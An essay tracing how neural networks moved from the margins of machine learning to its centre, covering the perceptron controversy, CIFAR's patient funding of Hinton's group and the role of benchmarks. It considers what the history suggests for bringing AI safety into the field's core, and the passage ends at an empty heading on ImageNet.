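# Deep learning's rise from minority to mainstream in machine learning, and what it suggests for AI safety

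## Neural networks before 2012 and how a field is challenged

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of its best-known products today use neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights. Around 2000, neural networks were unfashionable. Conferences rejected papers on them, ambitious researchers moved to other methods, and a handful of laboratories kept the approach going. In 2012, a neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest, and within a few years the approach took over most of the field under the name deep learning ("deep" refers to the many layers).

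Neural networks went from the margin of machine learning to its centre in a decade or so. AI safety, the research and practice meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm, might be able to do the same, and the way neural networks did it might be worth copying. But the two cases may have too little in common. Much depends on what caused the reversal, and participants and historians disagree about that. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a neural network is, why sensible people gave up on the idea twice, and what it generally takes to overturn the habits of a research field.

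### Units, weights and training

A single unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. In symbols, y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b a constant and f a fixed function. In the earliest models, f was 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Units in one layer feed units in the next, and the last layer gives the answer. Training means changing the weights until the answers are right.

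A recurring toy problem in this history shows why the layers matter. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when they differ. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR. With a threshold θ, the unit must stay off for (0,0), so θ cannot be negative. It must switch on for (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ then also exceeds θ, and the unit wrongly switches on for (1,1), so no choice of weights works. Adding a layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit in that layer detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit switches on when the first is on and the second is off.

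Backpropagation is a method for finding such weights automatically. Training starts from random weights. The network computes its output for an example, and a loss function measures the gap between that output and the right answer as a single number, L. The algorithm then computes the derivative ∂L/∂w for every weight, which is the rate at which L changes as that weight changes. For the last layer this is simple calculus. A weight further down affects the loss only through the units above it, so its derivative combines the effects along every path to the output (the chain rule). By starting at the output and moving down one layer at a time, the algorithm can reuse its earlier results. It then moves each weight a small step against its derivative, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process with the next example. The method needs a smooth f because the derivative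 of an on-off switch is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to change the weights.

Neural networks can be slow to learn. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recounts an experiment in which a small network learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles, each using one of only four possible input pairs. He remarked that one could be impressed that nobody had to program the network, or struck by how laboriously it learned.

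### What researchers preferred around 2000

The shape of the loss was a bigger worry than slowness. The loss L is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight. Training moves downhill, and in a landscape with many valleys it may stop in a poor one or stall on a flat stretch. Nobody could prove that a given network had reached the lowest point, or say how far off it was.

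Support vector machines came with a proof that training would find the best fit. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side, and a mathematical device called a kernel allows that boundary to curve. Finding the boundary is a convex problem, which means that a solution no small change can improve is the best one overall. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the quarrel between neural networks and their rivals, dates the method's emergence to 1992 and describes it as very effective on small datasets, the kind researchers' competitions mostly used. The proof covered only the search for the best fit within the chosen family of boundaries, and left open whether some other kind of model would predict better.

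Graphical models appealed for different reasons. In a Bayesian network, the version that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, each node represents something uncertain, such as a disease or a symptom, and each arrow represents a dependence between two of them. The rules of probability determine how a new observation should change every other belief in the network. If an expert has drawn the arrows and the data cover every node, training can be little more than counting how often things occur together. Users can also trace a conclusion back to the evidence for it, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network. The textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in 1995, which became the standard one in AI, gives a rough idea of the resulting balance in the field. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, it paid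 special attention to probabilistic methods and gave neural networks one chapter of 27.

The preference also had a practical basis. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that perhaps five laboratories in the world knew how to get a neural network to train, and that his own had tried and failed. Support vector machines took far less skill to use. Choosing one in 2000 was reasonable given the evidence then available.

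### The perceptron and the book of 1969

Neural networks had been through one boom and collapse by then. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built the perceptron, a machine for recognising images, with funding from the US Navy's research office. The hardware version sensed images with 400 photoelectric cells, and electric motors adjusted its weights as it learned. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected to have a finished machine in about a year, and that it would recognise its surroundings without human training.

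Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT thought this was leading people astray. They belonged to the rival school of symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules and logic, though Minsky had built neural networks himself as a student. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) examined mathematically what machines with a single layer of adjustable weights can compute. They found that such machines could easily do some tasks, such as telling triangles from squares, but that other tasks were impossible or required impractical amounts of resources. These included deciding whether a figure is all in one piece and computing parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd), of which XOR is the smallest case.

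Minsky and Papert offered only what they called an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to several layers would be sterile, and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Readers nevertheless took the book as a proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. A theorem guarantees that the training procedure for a single-layer perceptron will find weights that classify all the examples correctly, if such weights exist. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that this guarantee would carry over to more layers. The objection thirty years later, that the loss is not convex, was also about a missing guarantee.

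The sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied how a result about single-layer networks came to be taken as a judgment on neural networks in general. For his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he interviewed many of those involved and found that most of the people who could have answered the book had already left the field. Bernard Widrow's group had moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephones. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and went into robotics based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt remained, but his sponsor gave grants of around $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend hundreds of thousands or millions and had chosen symbolic AI. His colleague David Block published a reply in 1970, pointing out that the single-layer machine was hardly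 a typical perceptron, but it changed little. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the evidence was open to more than one reading, which sociologists of science call interpretative flexibility. In his view, the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and authorities, closed the controversy and led people to read *Perceptrons* as a refutation of all neural networks.

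Olazaran argues persuasively that the verdict on neural networks went further than the theorem. His case that technical merit played no part is weaker, because he assumes this from the outset as a principle of method. He holds that a controversy decides which side is superior, so superiority cannot explain the outcome. His own interviews allow a simpler explanation. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's Navy funding, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Another official at the same office recalled that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more funding well before the book appeared. Nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train several layers, and a funder could reasonably have tired of waiting.

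Minsky and Papert's recollections of *Perceptrons* shifted over time. In 1981, when neural networks were still out of favour, Minsky told an interviewer that the book had ended a literature of several thousand papers. By 1988, when the approach was back in fashion, Papert admitted to some hostility and to annoyance that misleading projects were getting funds, but he blamed the wider field for turning a study of what perceptrons are good for into a death sentence. He pointed out that more than half of the book consisted of findings in their favour.

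### The 1986 revival and the second decline

The revival of neural networks began outside the main AI departments. In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a meeting in La Jolla, California, that led to the formation of a group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists. In 1986 the group published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation in *Nature*. Networks with a middle layer could now learn XOR and much else that Minsky and Papert had shown a single layer could not.

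Cardon and colleagues list earlier versions of the algorithm from 1970, 1974 and 1985, the first only a year after *Perceptrons*. This is evidence against the view that neural networks were simply waiting for a missing piece of mathematics. Few people could see what the algorithm was for, or had computers powerful enough to make it very useful.

At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun trained a network on 9,298 handwritten digits from US mail, and by 1996 the company's digit-recognition technology was reading cheques in commercial machines. These practical results did not secure neural networks a place in machine learning. Cardon and colleagues date the bad years from 1995 to 2007. During that time the field lost institutional support, conferences rejected its papers, and a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio depended on backing from a Canadian research institute. One interviewee recalled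 that anyone who admitted to building a neural network could not get published, and that his colleagues had to make an effort to eat lunch with LeCun when he visited. Another remembered reviewers complaining year after year that neural networks were not convex.

These memories matter because the citation counts do not show the second decline. In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the rise and fall of the two schools by running two searches of Web of Science, a large index of academic publications. A search on terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network" found 106,278 publications, and one on symbolic terms such as "expert system", "knowledge representation" and "Prolog" found 65,522. They then compared how many publications from each school were being cited at different times between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the growth of the index as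 a whole. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks led again from the mid-1990s.

On this measure, neural networks were ahead during the years their champions remember as a winter. The two accounts are compatible because the curve compares neural networks with symbolic AI, which was collapsing at the time, and leaves out support vector machines, their main rival by then. A second chart in the same study, which maps the hundred most cited authors in AI by how often others cite them together, also doesn't separate the two rivals. It places Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of support vector machines, in the same cluster as Hinton and LeCun. The search terms would also pick up papers by engineers and chemists who used a neural network as a tool, which are little evidence of its standing among machine learning researchers.

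Citations, funding histories and interviews therefore document the first fall, but the evidence for the second is thinner. Cardon and colleagues held three interviews, all with French researchers who had helped to revive neural networks and were looking back after their side had won. The Communications of the ACM column also describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s, but as new and exciting to students in the mid-1990s, when they entered the second-year AI course at Manchester University. "Marginal" is probably the right word for their position, although the people concerned felt banished.

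### How sociologists describe a challenge to a field

Two theories from sociology help in comparing these episodes. In *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, Fligstein and McAdam (2011) treat any organised area of social life as a field, in which people and organisations compete while sharing a rough understanding of what the competition is about, who holds power and which moves are allowed. Incumbents have outsized influence, and the rules tend to serve their interests. Challengers hold lesser positions and can usually describe a different way of running the field, but they mostly conform and wait for an opening. Many fields also have governance units, internal bodies that uphold the rules, such as trade associations or the accrediting bodies of American universities. Fligstein and McAdam expect these units to protect the incumbents, though they may look neutral.

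In this theory, a field's crises usually start with a shock from a neighbouring field rather than from within. Incumbents usually survive the shock because they have more money and better-placed allies. A real contest begins only if somebody sees the change as a threat or an opportunity, has an organisation with which to act on it, and breaks with accepted practice. Others respond in kind, and the struggle lasts as long as people are unsure which rules hold. It ends in a settlement, which may be a new order or a repaired version of the old one.

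Fligstein and McAdam take their examples from the car industry, universities and the civil rights movement, so applying their scheme to neural networks is an inference. The fit is fairly good. Conference programme committees are obvious governance units, and a committee that rejects a paper because its loss function is not convex is enforcing a rule that suits the incumbents' methods. Control over such bodies was worth having, and after the revival The Scientist's *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field* described two organisations competing to run the subject's conferences and journals. The outside shocks in the scheme also occurred, though they did not always favour the challengers. From about 1965 growth in US science funding slowed and the military began to ask for practical results, which hurt Rosenblatt far more than it hurt symbolic AI. In the 1980s the price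 of computing fell, and researchers whom the big funders had shut out could afford their own machines.

The other theory deals with the challengers themselves. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, ask when a group that wants to change how a discipline works will get anywhere. They propose four conditions:

1. People of high status in the field are unhappy with its main tendencies. This makes it more likely that a movement will form at all.
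2. The movement can get at resources: funding, jobs, prestige, scarce equipment or data.
3. It has places where its members can spend sustained time with possible recruits.
4. It presents its ideas in a way that resonates with what people in the field already care about.

Resources are the clearest case, since Rosenblatt had too few and his opponents had plenty. The La Jolla meeting fits the recruitment condition. As for presentation, the 1986 group chose the phrase "parallel distributed processing" because "connectionism", the older name for neural network research, had a bad reputation, and Hinton similarly coined "deep learning" in 2006. Status fits least well, because Hinton was a junior academic in the mid-1980s and Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, away from the people who ran AI. Frickel and Gross claim only that their conditions make a movement more likely to succeed, so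 one poor fit does not refute their theory, but this also makes the theory hard to test against a single history.

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published an interview with Frickel about the theory, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Asked who might put such research to practical use, Frickel thought first of academics who want to change the direction of their own field. They may take comfort in the belief that the best ideas win by themselves, which he thought was mistaken. He argued that a good idea is necessary but not enough, and that ideas win when their champions organise. He also said that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for action, and that the case studies behind work of this kind do not generalise. Organisation helps a movement whether or not it is right. In his main example, the American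 climate debate, he said the deniers were the first to grasp that ideas need organised champions.

### What it would mean for safety to reach the core

AI never comes up in the interview, and applying either theory to AI safety requires a clearer idea of the goal. AI safety includes alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, as well as testing systems for dangerous abilities and working out how to keep control of a system that misbehaves. People who want all this work at the core of machine learning could mean any of several things.

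They could mean what the field publishes and rewards. Safety would then count in reviewing, hiring and prizes as accuracy does now, and students would learn about it in a first course. Reviewers today object when a paper proposes a new method without comparing it with existing ones. Safety would be core in this sense if they also objected when a paper on a powerful new system did not address how the system might do harm.

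A more demanding goal is for safety methods to become a routine part of training every system, even for developers with no interest in safety. Backpropagation is already so routine a part of building neural networks that hardly anyone calls themselves a backpropagation specialist. Success in publishing does not bring this about, since researchers could fill conferences with safety papers while companies trained their largest models much as before.

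Safety would belong to the core of release decisions if some person or body could keep a finished system from the public on safety grounds, and did so even when the delay cost its developer a great deal of money.

Deep learning changed what the field publishes and how it trains its systems without having to change who could block a release. Researchers adopted neural networks after 2012 because their results improved, and no one needed the power to forbid the alternatives. A safety veto stops a developer who would rather go ahead. A programme committee can refuse a paper, but it has no say over whether a company ships a product. The people who can impose a veto are mostly outside the research field, in company management and in government. Fligstein and McAdam observe that in modern societies only states have formal authority to set rules for other fields.

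## The view that patient funding of a small community was decisive

The results that won researchers over after 2012 came from people who had kept working on neural networks when they had little to gain by it. One explanation for deep learning's rise is that these people had steady funding. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that relies heavily on public money, began to support a small network of scientists under Geoffrey Hinton. It was still supporting them ten years later, when deep learning was the standard method.

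The researchers who benefited make this claim themselves. In *Deep Learning*, their 2015 survey for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit a group that CIFAR brought together with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. Hinton told CIFAR he had moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship. CIFAR's own writers go further. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, writes that the three men came together in the 2004 programme, and Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, writes that opinion on neural networks changed with CIFAR's support.

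The argument for this view is that an approach can die out, even if it is right, once nobody is learning how to use it. Students soon leave an approach that conferences reject, because they need publications to get jobs. Neural networks were especially vulnerable because so few laboratories knew how to train them. A modest sum that kept those laboratories in touch and brought in students could have had a disproportionately large effect.

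### How the programme worked

The programme was called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Before it began, about 15 computer scientists, biologists and engineers met in Vancouver with Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programmes to fund. Silverman was a physician by training and could not judge the mathematics. He later recalled that the room went quiet whenever Hinton spoke, and he liked the group's ambition and willingness to risk ostracism.

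Hinton, Bengio, the vision researcher David Fleet and others submitted the successful proposal in 2004. They promised to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use the findings to build machines that learn in similar ways. Their stated aims did not include beating support vector machines. According to Sandusky, the early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, along with the Canadian researchers Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas.

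The members met often. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists 17 CIFAR workshops that he helped to organise between 2004 and April 2012. Their subjects included inhibitory interneurons, the perception of human motion, learning algorithms and, in May 2011, the use of graphics processors for machine learning. Many took place in Vancouver in December, when the field's main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), was meeting there.

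In 2005 the programme added a week-long summer school in Toronto, with 28 participants chosen by competition. Hinton modelled it on the schools for connectionists that he had helped to run in the 1980s. According to the timetable in CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), Hinton and Bengio taught the new ways of training deep networks, three other tutors lectured on biological vision and the mathematics of perception, and 21 participants then gave talks. The speakers included Ilya Sutskever, later one of AlexNet's three authors, and several students from LeCun's laboratory in New York and Bengio's in Montreal. The school met Frickel and Gross's third condition for a successful movement, a place where members can spend sustained time with recruits.

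CIFAR committed the money for five years at a time. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which shares the programme's current name, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. Hinton led the programme for its first ten years.

### What it cost

Published figures for the programme's budget range from under $500,000 a year to $10 million. Hinton's list of grants is the best evidence, since he directed the programme and recorded each award. CIFAR gave him $10,000 in 2003 to develop the proposal, $2.5 million in 2004 for five years, and another $2.5 million in 2009 for the next five. The two larger grants come to $500,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars, since Hinton marks which amounts are in US dollars. Some accounts give a total of about $10 million over ten years, twice what he records. The figure of $10 million a year may come from mistaking that total for an annual budget.

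CIFAR's half a million dollars a year was too little to run these researchers' laboratories. Divided among only the eleven members named above, it comes to about $45,000 each, before the cost of workshops. They also had other research funding. From 2002 Hinton had a Canada Research Chair worth $200,000 a year, an operating grant of $121,000 a year from Canada's natural sciences council, and $487,714 over four years from a federal foundation and an Ontario trust for computing equipment. Together these come to about $440,000 a year, nearly as much as CIFAR was paying for the whole network.

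The Gatsby Foundation, a British charity, was another patient funder of the period. In 1998 it committed £10 million over ten years to a computational neuroscience unit in London that Hinton founded and ran until 2001. The money covered much besides neural networks for machine learning, but it was about twice CIFAR's annual amount, even before converting pounds to dollars, and it arrived in the middle of the supposed winter.

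CIFAR therefore mostly contributed meetings, teaching and a sense of belonging, while other bodies provided salaries and computers. This makes its programme look cheaper and more effective, but it also weakens the claim that CIFAR kept neural network research going, because ordinary Canadian research councils were doing a good part of that.

### Training one layer at a time

The group's best-known result before 2012 was a way of training networks with many layers. Backpropagation worked poorly on these networks because the training signal faded as it passed down through the layers. The derivative for a weight near the bottom contains one factor for each layer above it, and each factor includes the slope of the S-shaped function that units then used, which is never more than 1/4. Over five layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal to less than a thousandth of its original size, so the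 lowest layers hardly learn.

Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round this in *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* (2006) by giving each layer a task of its own before the whole network had to do anything. The building block was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units v for the data and a layer of hidden units h, with connections only between the two layers. Given an input, hidden unit j switches on with probability

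p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The hidden units then produce a reconstruction of the input by the same rule in reverse. Training strengthens the connections between units that are on together when the machine sees real data, and weakens those between units that are on together in the reconstruction:

Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction).

The angle brackets stand for averages over examples. The rule uses no labels, so the machine can learn from raw images. Once the first layer has learned, its weights stay fixed and its hidden activities serve as the data for a second machine, and so on up the stack. A final round of training with labels adjusts all the layers together. The earlier stages came to be called pretraining, and they give the final round starting weights that already capture some structure in the data.

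On a standard set of 10,000 handwritten test digits, the pretrained network had an error rate of 1.25 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for the best comparable support vector machine and about 1.5 per cent for ordinary backpropagation. The margin over the support vector machine was small, about 15 digits, but the result undermined the common belief that deep networks could not be trained. Bengio's and LeCun's laboratories soon published related results with their own layer-by-layer methods, which made the work harder to ignore. Hinton's students applied pretraining to speech, and their network for recognising phonemes did well in 2009. By 2012 Hinton was publishing on speech recognition with researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM.

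The method itself did not last. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that networks could do as well without pretraining if they had plenty of labelled data and used a simpler function, f(x) = max(0, x). Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so these factors no longer shrink the signal. AlexNet used such units in 2012 and learned from labelled images alone. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton conceded in 2015 that pretraining had turned out to be necessary only for small datasets. (Today's language models also go through a stage called pretraining, but there the entire network learns at once, by predicting text.)

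The group had not expected this. In his summer school slides, Bengio (2007) wrote that there was "no hope" of labelling enough data by hand to illustrate all the abstractions a learner needs, so machines would have to learn largely without labels. He was wrong about what would win over computer vision, since networks trained on hand-labelled images did so five years later. His remark looks better as a claim about everything a person knows, now that language models learn from unlabelled text.

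Pretraining was obsolete by the time the field adopted deep learning, which weakens the case for patient funding if CIFAR was paying for a technique. The case is stronger if CIFAR was paying for a group of people who would keep trying to make deep networks work, because several of the replacements for pretraining came from their laboratories.

### The workshop of 2007

Accounts of the winter often use one episode to represent the whole period. As participants tell it, the NIPS organisers rejected a proposal for a deep learning workshop in 2007, so the group held its own beside the conference with funding from CIFAR, and it drew more people than the official workshops.

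Hinton's list of events for December 2007 includes a CIFAR workshop in Vancouver called "Achieving Perceptual Invariance" but nothing on deep learning. The list covers only events that he helped to organise, so it neither confirms nor refutes the story of a deep learning meeting, which others may have run. The accounts of the refusal and the size of the crowd therefore rest on the memories of people with a stake in the story. The group had also held CIFAR workshops in Vancouver every December since 2003, so meeting alongside the conference was not new.

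The same records show that Hinton gave a two-hour tutorial on neural networks at NIPS in 2007 and one of its named lectures in 2009, so the conference had not shut him out. He had been a Fellow of the Royal Society since 1998 and had won a leading AI research prize in 2005. Programme committees may well have rejected his colleagues' papers and proposals in those years, but by then the movement had a leader of high standing, which is the first of Frickel and Gross's conditions and the one it had lacked in the 1980s.

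### Schmidhuber's objection

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA in Lugano, has long disputed this history. In a 2015 critique of the *Nature* survey, he argued, among other things, that its sentence on CIFAR referred only to its authors' own laboratories and left out related work that other funders had paid for. Alexey Ivakhnenko had trained deep networks layer by layer in Soviet Ukraine from 1965. In 1991, Schmidhuber had pretrained a stack of networks without labels, and his student Sepp Hochreiter had analysed the fading training signal.

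IDSIA was outside the CIFAR programme, and its later results are stronger evidence against the view that CIFAR's support was decisive. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and two colleagues trained large networks on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that can do many simple calculations at once. They used plain backpropagation, with no pretraining, and added distorted copies of the training images. Their error rate on handwritten digits was 0.35 per cent. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, the laboratory's convolutional networks won contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising German traffic signs. Such networks apply the same small set of weights across every part of an image. In the traffic-sign contest the network got 99.46 per cent right and human volunteers got 98.84 per cent. The entry from the laboratory of LeCun, a leading member of the CIFAR programme who specialised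 in convolutional networks, got 98.31 per cent.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton can fairly defend their wording, since reviving interest in an idea is different from having it first, and Ivakhnenko's earlier work did not help a student find a supervisor in 2005. They can also point out that IDSIA's contest wins did not convert computer vision researchers to deep learning, whereas AlexNet's win did. But AlexNet won a larger and better-known contest, so the contest may deserve the credit for converting them, rather than CIFAR's funding.

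A better defence drops the claim that CIFAR was decisive but keeps the claim that patient funding was. IDSIA was also a small institute, set up by a philanthropist's foundation in 1988, and Schmidhuber's group worked on neural networks there through the same unfashionable years. On this reading, there were at least two sheltered groups, and both produced networks that won contests. Schmidhuber's evidence then counts against CIFAR's special role, but it gives some support to the broader idea that unpopular research needs shelter somewhere.

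### Whether it would have happened anyway

Without the programme, Hinton would still have had his chair, his grants and his students. Sutskever was already one of those students when he spoke at the summer school. Graphics processors would have become cheaper and labelled datasets larger, and IDSIA would still have shown in 2011 what the two could do together. Somebody would probably have entered a large network in a major image contest within a few years of 2012. CIFAR more plausibly affected who did it and how fast the rest of the field followed. When companies and universities suddenly wanted people who could train deep networks, the programme had already taught a good number of such people, and its members had the contacts to start a conference, ICLR.

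CIFAR had funded Hinton before, which allows a rough test of how much patient funding can do by itself. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began in 1983, and Hinton's own record lists him as a CIFAR fellow from 1987 to 1998. At the end of those eleven years, neural networks were going out of fashion. The comparison is imperfect, because the first programme covered all of AI and was not built around neural networks. But it suggests that the second period of funding succeeded partly because by then computers were faster and more data was available.

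The evidence is also subject to selection bias, since people study this programme because it worked. Charities and research councils have given long, trusting support to many small groups with unpopular ideas, most of which presumably stayed unpopular for good reason. Nobody has counted these cases, so one success cannot show how often such funding succeeds. But this programme cost CIFAR only $5 million over ten years, and a funder could afford many failures at that price.

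### The lesson for AI safety, and CIFAR's own safety programme

None of these accounts draws a lesson for AI safety, so the following is an inference. If patient funding mattered, people who want safety at the core of machine learning should look for small groups whose approach the field dismisses, fund their meetings and students for at least five years, and leave them free to change their methods. A funder who had held Hinton's research network to its 2007 plans would have got better pretraining, whereas by 2011 the network was running a workshop on graphics processors.

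CIFAR can now apply this itself. When Canada set up its AI Safety Institute, CIFAR took charge of an independent research programme within it. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* gives the institute's budget as $50 million over five years, and *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the government's award to CIFAR at $27 million. Spread over five years, that award would be $5.4 million a year, more than ten times what Hinton's programme received, before adjusting for inflation.

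The individual awards are small and short. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects with $100,000 each for one year. By the end of 2025 the programme had awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects. Four more joined in February 2026 through an international alignment fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) gives their terms as $165,000 for a year, with a possible second. One uses game theory to look for guarantees about how several AI systems behave together. Another adapts the statistics of rare events to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. In March CIFAR announced over $1 million more for what it calls sociotechnical challenges in AI safety.

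In its June 2026 AI strategy, the federal government promised the institute another $50 million, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, which does not give CIFAR's share. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and evaluating AI models, according to *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy*, by the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences.

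The safety programme's directors told Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, that they wanted to create a community of specialists, which was also an aim of its predecessor. But a one-year grant is barely long enough for a postdoctoral researcher to finish a single project, and it gives a student little reason to commit a career to the subject. In 2004 CIFAR took on researchers whom others found odd, but its safety programme began with the part of the subject that a government could most easily defend. The directors chose to start with known and emerging risks and leave the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival for later, although the programme's stated concerns include loss of human control and its newer grants cover alignment.

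AI safety as a whole is also no longer neglected in the way neural networks were. In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave LawZero, Bengio's safety non-profit, $300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is sixty times what CIFAR spent on Hinton's network in a decade. The CIFAR precedent therefore applies best to groups that the new safety money does not reach, and a funder trying to follow it would have to pick them as Silverman did, without being able to tell whether they were right.

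## The view that an open contest with an agreed score was decisive

Patient funding kept a few groups working on neural networks, but it did not persuade anyone else that they were right. In 2011 most computer vision researchers still believed that neural networks could not compete with their own methods. Many changed their minds within a year or two of one contest result in 2012. On another view of deep learning's rise, that contest was decisive, together with the field's habit of settling arguments by comparing rival methods' scores on the same test. A field with this habit could scorn an approach for years and then adopt it almost at once, because the approach's supporters could win others over by getting the best score, without having to persuade them beforehand.

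The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) have made the fullest case for this view. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* draws on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and on 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They argue that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance. In their account, the field had learned in the 1980s to measure progress by accuracy on shared tests, and deep learning improved most on those tests as data and computing power grew.

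### How scores replaced argument

ARPA, the American military research agency that had preferred symbolic AI to Rosenblatt's perceptron, later became DARPA. Until the mid-1980s, it gave a few leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. An official history that Koch and Peterson cite describes them judging a project by how nervous the speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted.

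The alternative came from speech recognition, which had a terrible reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with only a small budget for the subject, proposed a competition that would show immediately what the funding had achieved. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech, and DARPA would test them on recordings no team had seen. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. DARPA called this the common task framework. Researchers now call the combination of a shared task, dataset and score a benchmark.

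Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on explicit rules. The technology company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a type of model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". It treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings and transcribes new speech by finding the words most likely to have produced it.

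To everyone's surprise, the statistical system won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and it won easily. The score was crude, since a mistake over "the" counted as much as a mistake over "not", but it settled a dispute that years of debate had not. One of Koch and Peterson's sources, John Makhoul, helped build the winning system, so this account comes at least partly from the winning side.

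Benchmarks spread from speech to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs turned a government collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, a test that anyone could use. Conferences began to hold contests without DARPA, and companies began to sponsor them. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score eventually became nearly a requirement for publishing at the main conferences.

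This view may give DARPA too much credit. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces benchmarks to the late 1950s and dates their return to favour to the late 1980s, when machine learning adopted the methods of pattern recognition. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, gives part of the credit to David Aha, a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers wanted a way to compare methods even when no grant depended on it. DARPA's contests probably sped up a change that would have happened without them.

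Scoring helped outsiders by letting them make their case through test results. The BBN team did not need to convince linguists that its picture of language was correct. A field's rules tend to favour its incumbents, as Fligstein and McAdam observe, but a shared test can work against them. Once incumbents have accepted accuracy on the test as the mark of a good method, they cannot easily dismiss a newcomer who scores much higher.

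But the field already had this system when neural networks were out of favour, so scoring alone cannot explain their return. According to Koch and Peterson, the main methods of the 1990s and 2000s were all reasonably competitive on the small datasets of the time. Reviewers could therefore consider other virtues, such as mathematical guarantees or how few examples a method needed. Neural networks needed a test they could win by too large a margin for reviewers to dismiss as a matter of taste.

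### Building and scoring ImageNet

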